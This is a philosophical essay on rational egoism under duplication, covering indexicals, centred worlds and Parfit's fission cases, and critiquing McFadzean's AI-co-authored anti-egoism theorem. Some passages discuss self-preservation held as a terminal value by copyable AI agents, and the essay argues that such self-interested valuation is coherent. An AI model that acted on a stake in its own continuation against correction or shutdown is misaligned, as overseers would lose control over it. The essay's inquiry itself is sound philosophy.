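# Whether egoism can be rescued by causal continuity, origin, location, computational weight or substrate

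## Egoism, indexical words and duplicated people

Egoism is the view that an agent's final aim is, or rationally should be, his own good. An egoist has to explain both "good" and "his." Existing theories identify a person's good with pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or the possession of things such as knowledge and virtue that are worth having whether or not one wants them. "His" seems to need no explanation, because an ordinary person has one body and one life, and at most one person next year could be him.

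In 1775 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote to Lord Kames asking whether, if the matter of his brain were one day made into two or three intelligent beings, they would all be Thomas Reid. An egoist who expected to be copied in this way would also have to decide which of the copies to provide for.

### What egoists hold

Psychological egoism is a claim about how people are, while other forms of egoism are claims about how people ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the view that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. On this view, she may still help other people, but only as a means to her own welfare, and she may be too weak-willed to do what would serve her best. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, few major philosophers have explicitly held the view, and Thomas Hobbes and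 Jeremy Bentham are the ones usually named.

Psychological egoism is an empirical claim, and a good deal of evidence counts against it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades does not appear to be after his own welfare. An egoist can reply that he did what he most wanted to do, but that makes every intentional act selfish by definition, and egoism is then no longer an empirical claim. The psychologist Daniel Batson tested several egoistic explanations of why people who feel empathy help more. If they help only to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, they should help less when they have an easier way to get rid of it, but they went on helping when Batson gave them one.

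None of this affects rational egoism, the view discussed from here on. A rational egoist holds that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. The "ought" covers everything a person has reason to do. Ethical egoism is the same claim with a moral "ought". A rational egoist can accept that people are in fact generous, and add that they often act against reason.

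Rational egoists are also neutral about time, so they accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. A thirty-year-old egoist pays into a pension even if he has no present desire for it. The person who draws the pension will look different, remember little of the year he paid into it, and perhaps hold opinions the thirty-year-old would dislike. The egoist pays anyway because that person will be him. He therefore can't apply his theory unless he can tell which future person will be him.

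Critics have long complained that egoism is arbitrary. If I proposed to maximise only the welfare of blue-eyed people, I would have to explain why eye colour matters, and an egoist must likewise explain why only one person's welfare matters. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick answered that the distinction between one individual and any other is "real and fundamental", so I am concerned with the quality of my own existence in a way that I am not concerned with anybody else's. Philosophers dispute how much this proves, since utilitarians accept that people are distinct without drawing an egoistic conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Sidgwick also assumed that "I" refers to a definite individual, in the future as well as now, and nobody in his day had a practical reason to doubt it.

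People also look after themselves for reasons that have nothing to do with egoism. A surgeon has good reason to keep her hands steady during an operation for the patient's sake, and she then values herself as a means. An example from *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien, 2023) shows the kind of concern that matters to an egoist. Ten people join a drug trial in which one gets the drug and the rest get a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists discover that whoever took the drug will very probably become paralysed. A participant who hears this feels sorry for that person. If she then learns that she is the one who took the drug, she has a different kind of reaction, which does not seem to depend on first working out how paralysis would affect her plans.

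The philosopher Kieran Setiya turned this reaction into a principle. According to this principle, the fact that an event will harm me is a reason for me to want it not to happen. The reason comes from the event's effect on my well-being, not its effects on anything else, and its force depends on its being first-personal, on the harm's being *mine*. Setiya thinks the principle is false, and Guillot and O'Brien answer him by defending the thought behind it. They also rightly distinguish self-concern from egoism. Someone can have a special reason to care about themselves and also have many reasons to care about other people, whereas an egoist recognises only reasons of self-concern.

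The difference between valuing oneself as a means and as an end becomes clear when a person can be replaced. Suppose an architect cares only about finishing a cathedral and guards his health for that purpose. If an exact duplicate of him would finish it equally well, he can die without losing anything he cared about. An egoist in the same position has to ask whether the duplicate would be *him*, a question the architect can ignore.

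### "I", "here" and "now"

The words that cause the trouble are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. "I" refers to Reid when Reid uses it and to Kames when Kames does, and "here" and "now" shift in the same way with place and time. Such words can seem to be mere abbreviations, as if a speaker could replace "I" with his name or a description of himself and still say the same thing.

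In 1979 the American philosopher John Perry told a story about himself in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* to show what is wrong with this. He noticed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and followed it with his cart around a tall counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. When he finally realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, he stopped and rearranged it.

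Perry behaved differently afterwards because he had learned something he would have put as "*I* am making a mess". He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief can't explain the change. Another description of himself wouldn't explain it either. He might have seen a bearded man in a blue shirt in a mirror, concluded that this man was the culprit, and set off after him without recognising himself. Even his name isn't enough, because a Perry who had forgotten who he was could believe that John Perry was making a mess and keep looking for him. Everyone else in the shop could also have believed this about John Perry, and none of them would have reached into their own carts.

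The word "now" works the same way. A professor knows that the department meeting starts at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office. Then he gets up and hurries out. He still believes that the meeting starts at noon, but he has also come to believe that it starts *now*. Philosophers still argue over whether such words are indispensable and in what sense. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, restated what he had meant by "essential indexicals" and maintained that, in that sense at least, there are some.

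The point extends from beliefs to desires, which matters for egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives an example in which A wants to lead and B wants to follow. They want different things and act differently as a result, but both favour the outcome in which A leads and B follows. So a list of the outcomes each of them favours, with everyone referred to by name, leaves out how their desires differ.

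### Centred worlds

The usual way to represent what the shopper learned comes from Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Philosophers often describe belief using possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way for everything to be. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to rule out the worlds where it doesn't. The more a person knows, the fewer worlds remain in which he might be living. On this picture, someone who had narrowed them down to one would have nothing left to find out.

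David Lewis described two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, and Lewis thought it surely was, then each god can know every fact about the world and still not know his place in it. Lewis made the same observation about a man with amnesia, a character he took from Perry, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads, among other things, a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. The books tell him more and more about the world, but to find out where he is, he needs a map with a dot marked "location of this map".

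Lewis concluded that the object of a belief is a property which the believer ascribes to himself. The shopper comes to ascribe to himself the property of making a mess. An equivalent formulation, and a handier one, uses centred worlds. A centred world is a triple ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ of a world, a time and an individual who exists in that world at that time; the time and the individual are the arrow that reads "you are here". What the shopper learned is then a set of triples, those in which *i* is making a mess at *t* in *w*. Ordinary beliefs fit the scheme too. The belief about glue is the set of all triples whose world is one where the glue dissolves, whatever the time and whoever the individual. (Perry preferred to leave the objects of belief as they were and to complicate the states of mind by which people come to believe them. Both accounts handle the shopper.)

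Values can be written in the same notation. If someone cares about the total happiness of everyone, his value is a function of the world alone, *V*(*w*), so a full description of what happens is enough for him to say how good it is. An egoist needs something more like *V*(*w*, *t*, *i*), the amount of good that comes to *i* in *w* from time *t* onwards. The same function can describe two egoists in the same world, and they will still quarrel over the last seat at a hockey match, because *i* is Ann for one and Bob for the other. This is consistent, as egoists have replied to critics who saw a contradiction, because their theory is not meant to give a neutral ranking of outcomes for Ann and Bob to share.

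A centred world picks out an individual *i* at one moment, but it does not settle who *i* will be later. An egoist planning for next year needs to know which person will then be him, which requires an account of what makes a later person the same as an earlier one.

### The same person and an exactly similar person

"The same" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls. They are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two balls. If I paint one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was yesterday, but it is still the same ball numerically. Parfit says that when people worry about their own future, they are thinking of numerical identity. I may believe that marriage will make me a different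 person, but that doesn't make marriage a kind of death, because someone alive afterwards will still be me, however much I have changed.

In everyday life, one rarely occurs without the other in a way that could confuse anyone. Parfit used an imaginary machine, the teletransporter, to separate them. A traveller on Earth presses a button. The machine records the exact state of every cell in his body, destroying the body as it does so, and sends the record by radio to Mars. Another machine there builds a perfect copy out of fresh organic matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember the traveller's whole life up to the press of the button, and is just like the traveller in every other respect.

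Some people think the traveller has survived and that the teletransporter is the fastest way to travel. Others think he is dead and a replica has taken his place. They disagree about what makes a later self the same person as an earlier one. If it is having the same body, with no gap in its history, the traveller did not survive. He may well have survived if it is psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character between one stage of a life and the next. An egoist has to decide which view to accept before he presses the button. His question is at least clear, because there is only one man on Mars, and that man either is or is not the person whose good the egoist seeks.

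If the radio signal reaches two receivers, two men wake up on Mars in separate booths, each exactly like the traveller and each remembering the same childhood. Neither has a better claim than the other to be him. They cannot both be numerically identical to him, because numerical identity is transitive. If the man in the left booth were the traveller, and the traveller were the man in the right booth, then the man in the left booth would be the man in the right booth, yet there are two men. The same argument applies to Parfit's case of a brain divided between two bodies.

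Suppose the company that runs the machine asks the traveller, before he leaves, which of the two people at the other end should get a comfortable hotel room and which should get a prison cell. Someone who cares equally about everyone will not mind who gets which. The egoist wants the hotel room for himself, but he cannot say whether that means the person in the left booth or the one in the right. "My future good" used to pick out one thing to aim at, and now it has two candidates. Learning more would not help him, since he already knows everything that will happen in both booths.

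The puzzle also arises in ordinary programming. In *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford, Moore and Gottlieb give their students the transporter case and then one in which a developer calls the same AI model twice, once to write some code and once to check it. The two calls differ only in the text they are given to work from, and Moore and Gottlieb ask whether the calls are two agents or one.

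### Two ways to write down a selfish value

Once the two men have woken up on Mars, each knows that he wants the hotel room for himself. They are in conflict because they inherited the same wish, word for word.

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains how this can happen using two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things and might end up shooting at each other. Their preferences look alike because the word "my" lets the same sentence describe both. Armstrong clears up the confusion by replacing "my" with what it refers to, which shows that one man is for France and the other for Prussia.

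A selfish value can likewise be written in two ways. In the pronoun form, it is "my good", and whose good that is depends on who holds the value, just as "my country" depends on the speaker. In the description form, it is "the good of the individual who is F", where F is a description without words like "I", "here" and "now". This value concerns the same individual whoever holds it. If F is "the man in the left booth" and both men on Mars hold the value, they both want the man in the left booth to get the hotel room.

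Armstrong needed the distinction because he was studying how copies of one person should decide when none of them can tell which copy she is. Copies who want to maximise everybody's well-being, or to achieve some outside goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, want the same thing in both forms and can act as one. Selfish copies would all phrase their preference as "everything to me!", but each wants the gain for herself, so they cannot act as one. Armstrong adds that selfishness is not clearly defined in such cases. He distinguishes a psychological version from a physical one, and the two lead to different decisions.

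An egoist with no duplicate never has to choose between the pronoun form and the description form, because "my good" and "the good of the man born in such a place on such a day" pick out the same person. The man at the ticket desk does have to choose. If he states his value in the pronoun form, the clerk can't use it to decide, and if he states it in the description form, he must first find an F that singles out one person.

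David McFadzean (2025), in *Against the Recovery of Egoism*, a self-published paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, assembles five candidates in order to argue against them. His quarrel is only with people who value themselves as an end; he has no objection to an agent who preserves himself for the sake of some other goal. The five candidates are these:

- "Me" refers to a causal process, the continuous chain of computation that runs from the agent's present state into the future, and copies that are not on the chain do not matter.
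- The original has a special status, and any copy that comes later is derivative.
- What counts is whatever happens near the place and time that the agent now occupies.
- Each running instance of the agent counts for more the longer it runs, the faster it runs or the more hardware it runs on.
- Only instances made of, or running on, one particular physical substrate count at all.

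## The argument that egoism depends on a label

McFadzean thinks all five candidates fail for the same reason, which he set out in a companion paper, *Why Indexical Valuation Fails Under Reflective Agency*, dated 15 December 2025. He argues that an egoist's values depend on which individual in the egoist's picture of the world carries the label "me", and that a coherent agent's values can't depend on a label. He regards this as a mistake about meaning and does not accuse the egoist of a moral fault.

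Like *Against the Recovery of Egoism*, the paper is self-published and lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. Morningstar, an AI agent that works as an engineer at a company called Archetech, has published notes on the whole series. Morningstar's *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025) dates the founding of the group behind the papers to 21 December, six days after the two papers. Morningstar's *Axionic Papers* (2026) describes the notes as "interpretations" and refers readers to the lab for the authoritative text. The definitions and proof below follow the summary in Morningstar's *I.3 — Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, so an error in a formula could be Morningstar's. No philosopher outside the project appears to have published a reply.

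### Exchanging two names

The argument concerns an agent who can reflect on his own situation. He has a model of the world and a model of himself as one of the things that act in it, and he knows that there may be several of him: copies, simulations or successors. Call two of them A₁ and A₂, and suppose that exactly one, A₁, will survive. The agent cares only about his own survival:

V(*h*) = 1 if I survive in *h*, and 0 otherwise.

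Here *h* is a history, a complete account of what happens in a world. It is worth 1 if "I" stands for A₁ and 0 if "I" stands for A₂, although the same people live and die in either case. McFadzean holds that the two ways of assigning "I" are equally accurate, so the agent has given one history two incompatible values.

To turn the case into a theorem, he needs to define precisely what it means to change only the labels. Let π be a rule that reassigns the names of the entities in a model, leaving none out and using none twice. The simplest such rule swaps just two names. π is a *model-preserving relabelling* if it changes neither the model's structure nor its predictions about anything observable, setting aside predictions that contain "I", "here" or "now". For example, if two new coins in a till share every property that the model records, swapping their names throughout leaves every true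 sentence about the till true.

A valuation V is then *representation-invariant* if

V(*h*) = V(π·*h*)

for every history and every model-preserving relabelling, where π·*h* is the history *h* with its names exchanged. If the equation fails for even one history and one relabelling, McFadzean calls the valuation *essentially indexical*.

These are only definitions, and an egoist could readily accept them and admit to being essentially indexical. McFadzean's case against him rests on a postulate about coherence. If two descriptions of the world differ only by a model-preserving relabelling and make identical predictions, a reflectively coherent agent must not value them differently merely because of the relabelling. This is hard to dispute in ordinary cases. For example, someone who would pay to protect a mountain under its Nepali name but not under its English one has not understood that both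 names refer to the same mountain.

The theorem concerns two entities, *a* and *b*, that share every predicate in the model except indexical ones, and whose exchange is model-preserving. According to the theorem, any valuation that privileges whatever "me" refers to, when "me" refers to *a*, is essentially indexical. The proof is short:

1. Let π exchange *a* and *b*, and take a history *h* in which *a* gets what the egoist wants for himself, such as survival, while *b* does not.
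2. The egoist, who calls *a* "me", gives *h* a high value.
3. In π·*h* it is *b* who survives and *a* who does not. The egoist still privileges *a*, so he gives π·*h* a lower value.
4. But *h* and π·*h* correspond to the same physical world, so V(*h*) ≠ V(π·*h*) and the valuation is not representation-invariant.

By the postulate, a reflectively coherent agent can't have such a valuation. McFadzean describes three options for an agent who has one. The agent can keep to one assignment of "I", which would be arbitrary. It can pick an assignment at random, which makes it no more coherent. Or it can restate its values using only what relabelling leaves unchanged, and McFadzean thinks reflection will lead it to do this.

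McFadzean supports the postulate with an analogy from physics. An astronomer needs coordinates to say where a planet is, but the laws of motion don't depend on where she puts the origin. If a supposed law gave different results when she moved the origin from London to Paris, she would conclude it wasn't a law. On his view, "me" is the origin of an agent's coordinate system. The agent needs it to find his way about, but it has no place in a statement of what is valuable for its own sake. Morningstar's *From Parfit to Invariance*, a summary of the blog post that announced the papers, presents this as a step beyond Parfit, who had weakened the egoist's appeal to identity but left room for a special concern for oneself that doesn't depend on identity.

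### What the theorem would leave standing

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't give anyone a reason to be kind. The theorem excludes one way of picking out what has value, but the notes state that it doesn't imply equal concern, a method of adding up different people's welfare, or any moral obligation. An agent that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, the stock example of an AI with a useless goal, passes the test because changing two names doesn't change the number of paperclips. An agent that cares only about the welfare of red-haired people also passes.

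The theorem also excludes preferences that have nothing to do with egoism, such as a mother's preference for her daughter Ann over an exact duplicate of Ann. The proof still works if "Ann survives" replaces "I survive". The mother gives *h* a high value because Ann lives, and π·*h* a lower one because the duplicate lives instead. Morningstar's *II.3 — Candidate Semantic Invariants*, a later paper in the series, appears to exclude this preference too. It reports a constraint that whatever is to stay constant in how an agent interprets its goals, as its picture of the world improves, must not depend on "privileged ontological atoms". A particular daughter seems to be as much a privileged item of this kind as a particular "me". Many people would think that a parent may love one child and not an exact copy of her. If they are right, something is wrong with a premise, and non-egoists are also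 entitled to ask which one.

### Two duplicates and one survivor

In the proof, *a* and *b* share all their non-indexical predicates, yet *a* survives and *b* does not. "Survives" is itself a non-indexical predicate, so after the outcome anybody can tell *a* from *b* by checking which of them is alive. The symmetry can therefore hold only before the outcome, when the two are alike and either might survive.

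If that is where the symmetry lies, *h* and π·*h* look like two possible outcomes, one in which *a* lives and one in which *b* does. The postulate is about two descriptions of one outcome, so an agent who values two outcomes differently does not violate it. *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* (Adams, 1979) describes a very similar case, with two globes, Castor and Pollux, that are exactly alike, including their inhabitants. In one possible future Castor ceases to exist and Pollux goes on, and in another the reverse happens. Nobody could tell these futures apart by describing them in purely general terms. But for somebody living on Castor, the difference is whether they are annihilated or somebody else is. Adams concluded that there are facts about which individual is which that don't follow from any facts about what the individuals are like.

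Other philosophers reject this conclusion because they think a complete description in general terms leaves nothing out. On their view, there is only one future here, in which one of two similar globes is lost. McFadzean needs a view like this to say that *h* and π·*h* are the same world, and that is a substantial metaphysical claim to base on an analogy with coordinates.

Exact symmetry is also rarer than the theorem suggests. Two duplicates in a room stand at different distances from the door, so the non-indexical predicate "nearer the door" distinguishes them unless the model leaves out the room. McFadzean objects to the rescues of egoism on the grounds that a better model may reveal two candidates where the old one showed a single "me", but a better model may also reveal a difference between candidates that the old one left out. This reply doesn't help the egoist much, since he would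 hardly want his future to depend on who is nearer the door. It does mean that the theorem, as stated, doesn't apply to an ordinary person who has no duplicate, unless the mere possibility of one is enough, which McFadzean believes but would have to show.

### Moving the centre as well as the history

If McFadzean is right that *h* and π·*h* are one world under two sets of names, the egoist has a better objection. Suppose a hospital lists two exactly similar patients in its register as A₁ and A₂, with A₁ scheduled for surgery, and a clerk swaps the two names throughout the register. If he also swaps the wristbands, the same man still goes to surgery, but if he forgets to, the wrong man goes. The surgeon's practice of operating on the patient whose wristband matches the register is not to blame for that mistake.

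The egoist's "me" corresponds to a wristband. Let U(*h*, *x*) be the welfare of *x* in history *h*, which is the earlier centred value *V*(*w*, *t*, *i*) with the time left out. In the example, welfare is just survival, so U is 1 if *x* lives and 0 if *x* dies.

| History | Centre on A₁ | Centre on A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *h*, in which "A₁" survives | 1 | 0 |
| π·*h*, in which "A₂" survives | 0 | 1 |

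A complete relabelling changes the names in the history and the name at the centre together, which takes us from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The value is 1 in both places. The same holds for any relabelling at all:

U(π·*h*, π·*x*) = U(*h*, *x*).

Whatever is true of *x* in *h* is also true of π·*x* in π·*h*, including how well things go for that person. So egoism defined on centred worlds is invariant under relabelling.

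McFadzean's proof instead compares the top left of the table with the bottom left, where the names in the history are exchanged but the centre stays on the old name. His example of A₁ and A₂ compares the top left with the top right, where the centre moves and the history stays the same. The value changes from 1 to 0 in both cases, but neither comparison is between two descriptions of one centred world.

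McFadzean could answer that a valuation should not include a centre. His V takes only a history as its argument, which leaves no place for one. But that depends on the further premise that value attaches only to uncentred worlds, which egoists deny and the postulate does not imply. Someone can agree that merely redescribing a thing never changes its value and still hold that a history has one value for A₁ and another for A₂.

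The clause about identical predictions doesn't supply it either. Model-preserving relabellings preserve predictions about *non-indexical* observables. Suppose A₁ is about to be saved and A₂ is about to be killed. Moving "I" from A₁ to A₂ leaves every impersonal prediction unchanged, but it changes "I will be alive tomorrow" from true to false. McFadzean can call the two assignments equivalent only by setting aside the prediction an egoist cares about most. He also calls them equally accurate, but when A₁ thinks "I", A₁ refers to himself. If A₁ doesn't know which of the two he is, he is ignorant of his place in the world, as Lewis's two gods were. He can think it equally likely that he is either and value his prospects accordingly, so he doesn't need to pick an assignment at random.

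The analogy with coordinates is also less damaging to egoism than it seems. Physicists often use quantities that relate one thing to another, such as the distance between two ships or the speed of a train relative to a platform. A navigator who moves the origin will calculate the same distance between the ships, provided she recalculates both positions. On the centred account, "the welfare of *x*" behaves like such a distance. McFadzean is right that a law of physics which mentioned "here" would be suspect, but rational egoism does not single anyone out in that way. Under it, Ann should pursue Ann's good and Bob should pursue Bob's, and the principle would read the same if they exchanged names.

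A companion paper from the following day contains a formula that egoism can pass. Morningstar's *I.6 — Kernel Formal Properties* gives the requirement of "anti-indexicality" as

V(*a* | M, I, K) = V(*a* | π(M), π(I), K)

for any exchange π of similar instances of the agent. In this formula *a* is an action, M the agent's model, K a set of fixed constraints on the agent and I the interpretation, which assigns a referent to each word in the agent's goals. The exchange applies to the model and the interpretation together. Take "my survival" as the goal, with "my" referring to A₁, and let the action be pressing a button that saves A₁. After the exchange, the model describes the button as saving A₂, and the interpretation assigns "my" to A₂ too. The action has the same value as before, which is the result the centred account predicts.

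The same paper nevertheless lists self-preservation held as a terminal value among the signs that an agent has failed the requirement. It also proposes a test in which somebody duplicates the agent, swaps "me" and "other", and looks for a change in value. An egoist would fail that test if the swap moved only the word "me", but the formula describes a different swap. Morningstar's *I.5 — Kernel Checklist* has a similar mismatch. It excludes the choice of values from its scope, yet it counts a terminal goal of "protect myself" as a failure. It also requires a map that carries an agent's goals across whenever the agent's way of representing the world changes. An egoist would meet that requirement if the map carried "me" across with everything else.

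### Whether value needs a centre

The premise that value attaches to uncentred worlds could still be true, and a problem with Lewis's account of desire gives it some support. On that account, the object of a desire is a property that one wants to have, so a man who wants world peace wants to have the property of living in a peaceful world. But he may want peace whether or not he exists, and in a peaceful world without him, he has no properties. In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner raises a similar problem and traces it to Lewis's view of what it takes for an attitude to fit a world. Turner says that to desire something is to want the world to be the way the content of the desire depicts it.

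This is a good reason to think that some desires are about the world and not about oneself. McFadzean needs this to be true of all final values, and the wish for world peace is a convenient example because it is so impersonal. The wish not to be the one who has the operation would have been a harder case. Lewis argued that properties can serve as the objects of attitudes wherever propositions can, and sometimes where propositions can't. Robert Stalnaker, who had developed the rival possible-worlds account furthest, later accepted a modified version of the centred one, as Ninan notes in *Self-Location and Other-Location*. So the uncentred account is not a neutral starting point that an egoist has to argue against.

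These writers were mostly asking what people believe and want. A critic can accept everything they say and still deny that it is rational to want one's own good for its own sake, but he would need an objection other than that egoism makes no sense. Ayars and Rosen (2021), in *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms*, discuss rational egoism as a problem for philosophers who think that accepting a norm is an attitude and not a belief, since these philosophers have to say what attitude an egoist has. Ayars and Rosen credit James Dreier and Allan Gibbard with describing a coherent one, although they argue that these accounts fail for other agent-centred theories. If Dreier and Gibbard succeeded for egoism, there is at least a coherent state of mind that an egoist could have.

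McFadzean's project has a separate argument, the "Anti-Egoism Lemma", which does not rely on relabelling. As Morningstar's *Sequence 12* (2026) summarises it, an agent who values only his own agency must claim that only his futures are authored by someone. This requires him to deny that systems built exactly like him are agents, which destroys the general concept of an agent that his picture of himself depends on. But an egoist doesn't have to claim that only his futures are authored. He can admit that his duplicate plans, chooses and suffers just as he does and still pursue his own good, as he has always done with his neighbours.

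### When only the copies change names

The swap has more force when the egoist is not one of the two individuals who change names. Put the centre on the traveller before he presses the button of the teletransporter, and let π exchange only the two men who will wake up on Mars. The traveller keeps his own name, so π·*x* = *x*, and the equation for centred values becomes

U(π·*h*, *x*) = U(*h*, *x*).

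If the two men stand in exactly the same relation to the traveller, he must value a hotel room for one as much as a hotel room for the other. He can't justify favouring one of them by calling him "me", because his present position gives him no reason to apply the label to one rather than the other. He may still care about both of them more than about everyone else on Mars. But if he wants to provide for only one, he has to find a difference between them that matters, and each of the five candidates is an attempt to identify one.

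McFadzean thinks that these attempts all have the same structure. Morningstar's *I.3.1 — Against the Recovery of Egoism* gives it as four steps:

1. Find a predicate P, such as being the original or occupying a certain place.
2. Claim that exactly one individual satisfies P.
3. Make that individual the sole object of final value.
4. Treat any case in which P fails to single out one individual as pathological, negligible or irrelevant.

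He disputes the last step. He argues that a reflectively coherent agent can't ignore a possibility that an improved version of its own model might contain, so an egoist who relies on P must say what he would value if several individuals satisfied P. He concludes that all five either bring back an unexplained "me" or give up on having a privileged individual.

An egoist who rejects the theorem can still find this pattern useful, because it shows where a criterion is likely to go wrong. Three questions are worth putting to each one:

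- Can several individuals satisfy it at once?
- Would an agent who does not satisfy it, but holds the same values, still favour himself?
- Can anyone state it without using "I", "here", "now" or "this"?

Suppose an egoist identifies himself as the wearer of the signet ring that a certain London jeweller made in 1820. Only one person can wear the ring at a time, so the criterion never picks out two people at once. Then a thief steals the ring and wears it. If the victim holds his value in the description form, as the good of whoever wears the ring, he should now want the thief to prosper, so he is no longer favouring himself. He might try to repair the criterion by specifying the person who was wearing the ring when *I* adopted *this* value. That picks out the right man, but only by using "I" and "this", which the criterion was supposed to replace.

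## Causal continuity and branching futures

If a man exactly like the traveller in the teletransporter story, memories included, came into being by coincidence on a distant planet, the traveller would have no reason to provide for that man's old age. Nothing in the traveller's life made the man what he is, and he would have been the same if the traveller had lived differently. But the traveller does have a reason to provide for the person who wakes up in his own bed tomorrow, because that person will have his opinions, plans and memories as a result of the traveller having them tonight.

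For a continuity theorist, "me" refers to a process, a chain of stages in which each stage causes the next in the right way. The theorist has to add "in the right way" because some causal links to my life clearly don't make someone me. If an actor memorizes my life from my diaries, my life has caused some of his thoughts, but he hasn't become me.

The theory has several advantages. It explains why an egoist pays into a pension, since the pensioner's states will descend from his own however much he changes. It also distinguishes a person from someone exactly like him. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that a psychological theory of identity could do this, and Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, answered that it can if it requires causal continuity. Because anyone can trace a chain of causes, we can seemingly use the theory to identify which later individual an earlier one leads to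 without using the word "I".

### What has to continue

Memory is the obvious link between the stages, but it threatens to bring "me" straight back. Thomas Reid held that when he remembered doing something, part of what he remembered was that *he* had done it. If that is what memory is, a theory that explains "me" by memory has already used "me" in the explanation, as McFadzean would expect. Parfit avoided the circle with a concept he adapted from Sydney Shoemaker and called q-memory. A person q-remembers an experience if

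1. she has a belief about a past experience, and it seems to her like a memory;
2. somebody had that experience;
3. the experience gave rise to her belief in the way that experiences ordinarily give rise to memories of them.

The definition of q-memory doesn't require the person who has the q-memory to have had the original experience. An ordinary memory is a q-memory of one's own experience. A theorist can treat intentions the same way, and so can describe the whole chain of memories and intentions before asking which of them belong to the same person.

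Psychological *connectedness* consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the q-memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or two expressions of a lasting trait. Psychological *continuity* requires only overlapping chains of these links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being five, but she is continuous with the child if at eighty she remembers much of being sixty, at sixty much of being forty, and so on back to five. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over the years, but continuity does not weaken as the chain gets longer.

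Barry Dainton, another British philosopher, looks to the stream of experience instead. While someone is awake, each moment of consciousness runs into the next, and Dainton holds that this flow makes him the same person over time, even if he loses his memories. Dreamless sleep interrupts the flow, so Dainton appeals to the capacity for such experience, which a sleeper still has. The difference between the two views matters to an egoist. Suppose a doctor will wipe out my memories and character tonight, and tomorrow somebody will have a terrible toothache in what is now my mouth. On a psychological view, the toothache will hardly be mine, but on Dainton's view it will be, provided the stream or the capacity for it has continued.

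An egoist who needs exactly one successor might prefer the stream, because it is hard to imagine one's own consciousness splitting. Parfit tried to show that it can be imagined. Surgeons had cut the connection between the hemispheres of some epileptic patients' brains, which seemed to leave each patient with two separate spheres of consciousness. Parfit supposed that he could disconnect his own hemispheres at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last problem, so he divides his mind, works on one calculation with each hand, and then reunites his mind to write up the better result. While working with his right hand, he can see his left hand writing and wonder how he is doing in the other stream. He never experiences a split. Each stream seems to continue from the single stream before it, except that he has lost half his visual field and the feeling in half his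 body. If this is possible, a stream of consciousness can split, and Dainton's version can't guarantee a single successor either.

### One brain in two bodies

The exam ends with one person in one body. Parfit took a harder case from the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide my brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have my character and seem to remember my life. I must be neither of them, one of them, or both.

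It is hard to believe that I am neither of the resulting people. Most people would agree, after some thought, that I survive if my whole brain is transplanted into a new body. People have survived the destruction of half their brains, so I would presumably survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It would be strange if I failed to survive just because they transplanted the other half too. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) states the premise behind his question, that more "you-ish stuff" in the world can't turn survival into non-survival.

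It is no easier to believe that I am just one of them. The two halves are exactly similar, and so at first are the two people, so it is hard to see what could make me one and not the other. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* defends the idea that there is nevertheless such a fact, beyond every kind of continuity. If I imagine the operation from the inside, it seems that I will wake up as one person, as the other, or not at all, and that these are different outcomes. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, suggests that science might one day discover something of the kind, and compares it with fatherhood. Before genetics, people could reasonably think that in some societies being a child's father meant only playing that role. Then biologists found a further fact, and many people care about it. An egoist may hope for a similar discovery about himself, but he can't use it until somebody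 makes it, and then he would be relying on the new fact, not on causal continuity.

The argument about the two booths on Mars also applies to my being both, since two people can't each be identical to one. Parfit looked for ways round it. One could say that I now have two bodies and a divided mind, but the two might live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. Or one could say that the two together make up one person, as the Pope's three crowns make one crown. But if they fought a duel and one shot the other dead, it would be unclear how many people had been fighting, and whether the killing was a murder, a suicide or both.

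Parfit concluded that if I divide, I should stop asking which of the two resulting people is me. My relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, because I would have survived if I had stood in exactly that relation to only one of them. Regarding division as death would be like regarding taking a drug that could double my years of life as death, except that in division the extra years run side by side. So identity can't be what matters, because one person can't be identical to two. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called what does matter relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause.

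### Attempts to keep one successor

The simplest way to give the egoist a definite object of concern again is to add a condition that rules out branching. Parfit sketched a criterion of this kind for using the words "same person", on which X and Y are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else who lives at the same time as either of them is continuous with the other. When I divide, this condition fails, and neither of the resulting people is me.

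This clause is harmless as a rule about words, but it is a terrible guide for an egoist. Suppose an egoist is to have the two transplants tomorrow, and if both succeed, each of the resulting people will have a long and happy life. If he cares only about survival under this clause, he should bribe a nurse to destroy one half of his brain. The bribe would let him call the person who wakes up with the other half "me", but it would do nothing for that person, who would have had the same thoughts in the same bed anyway.

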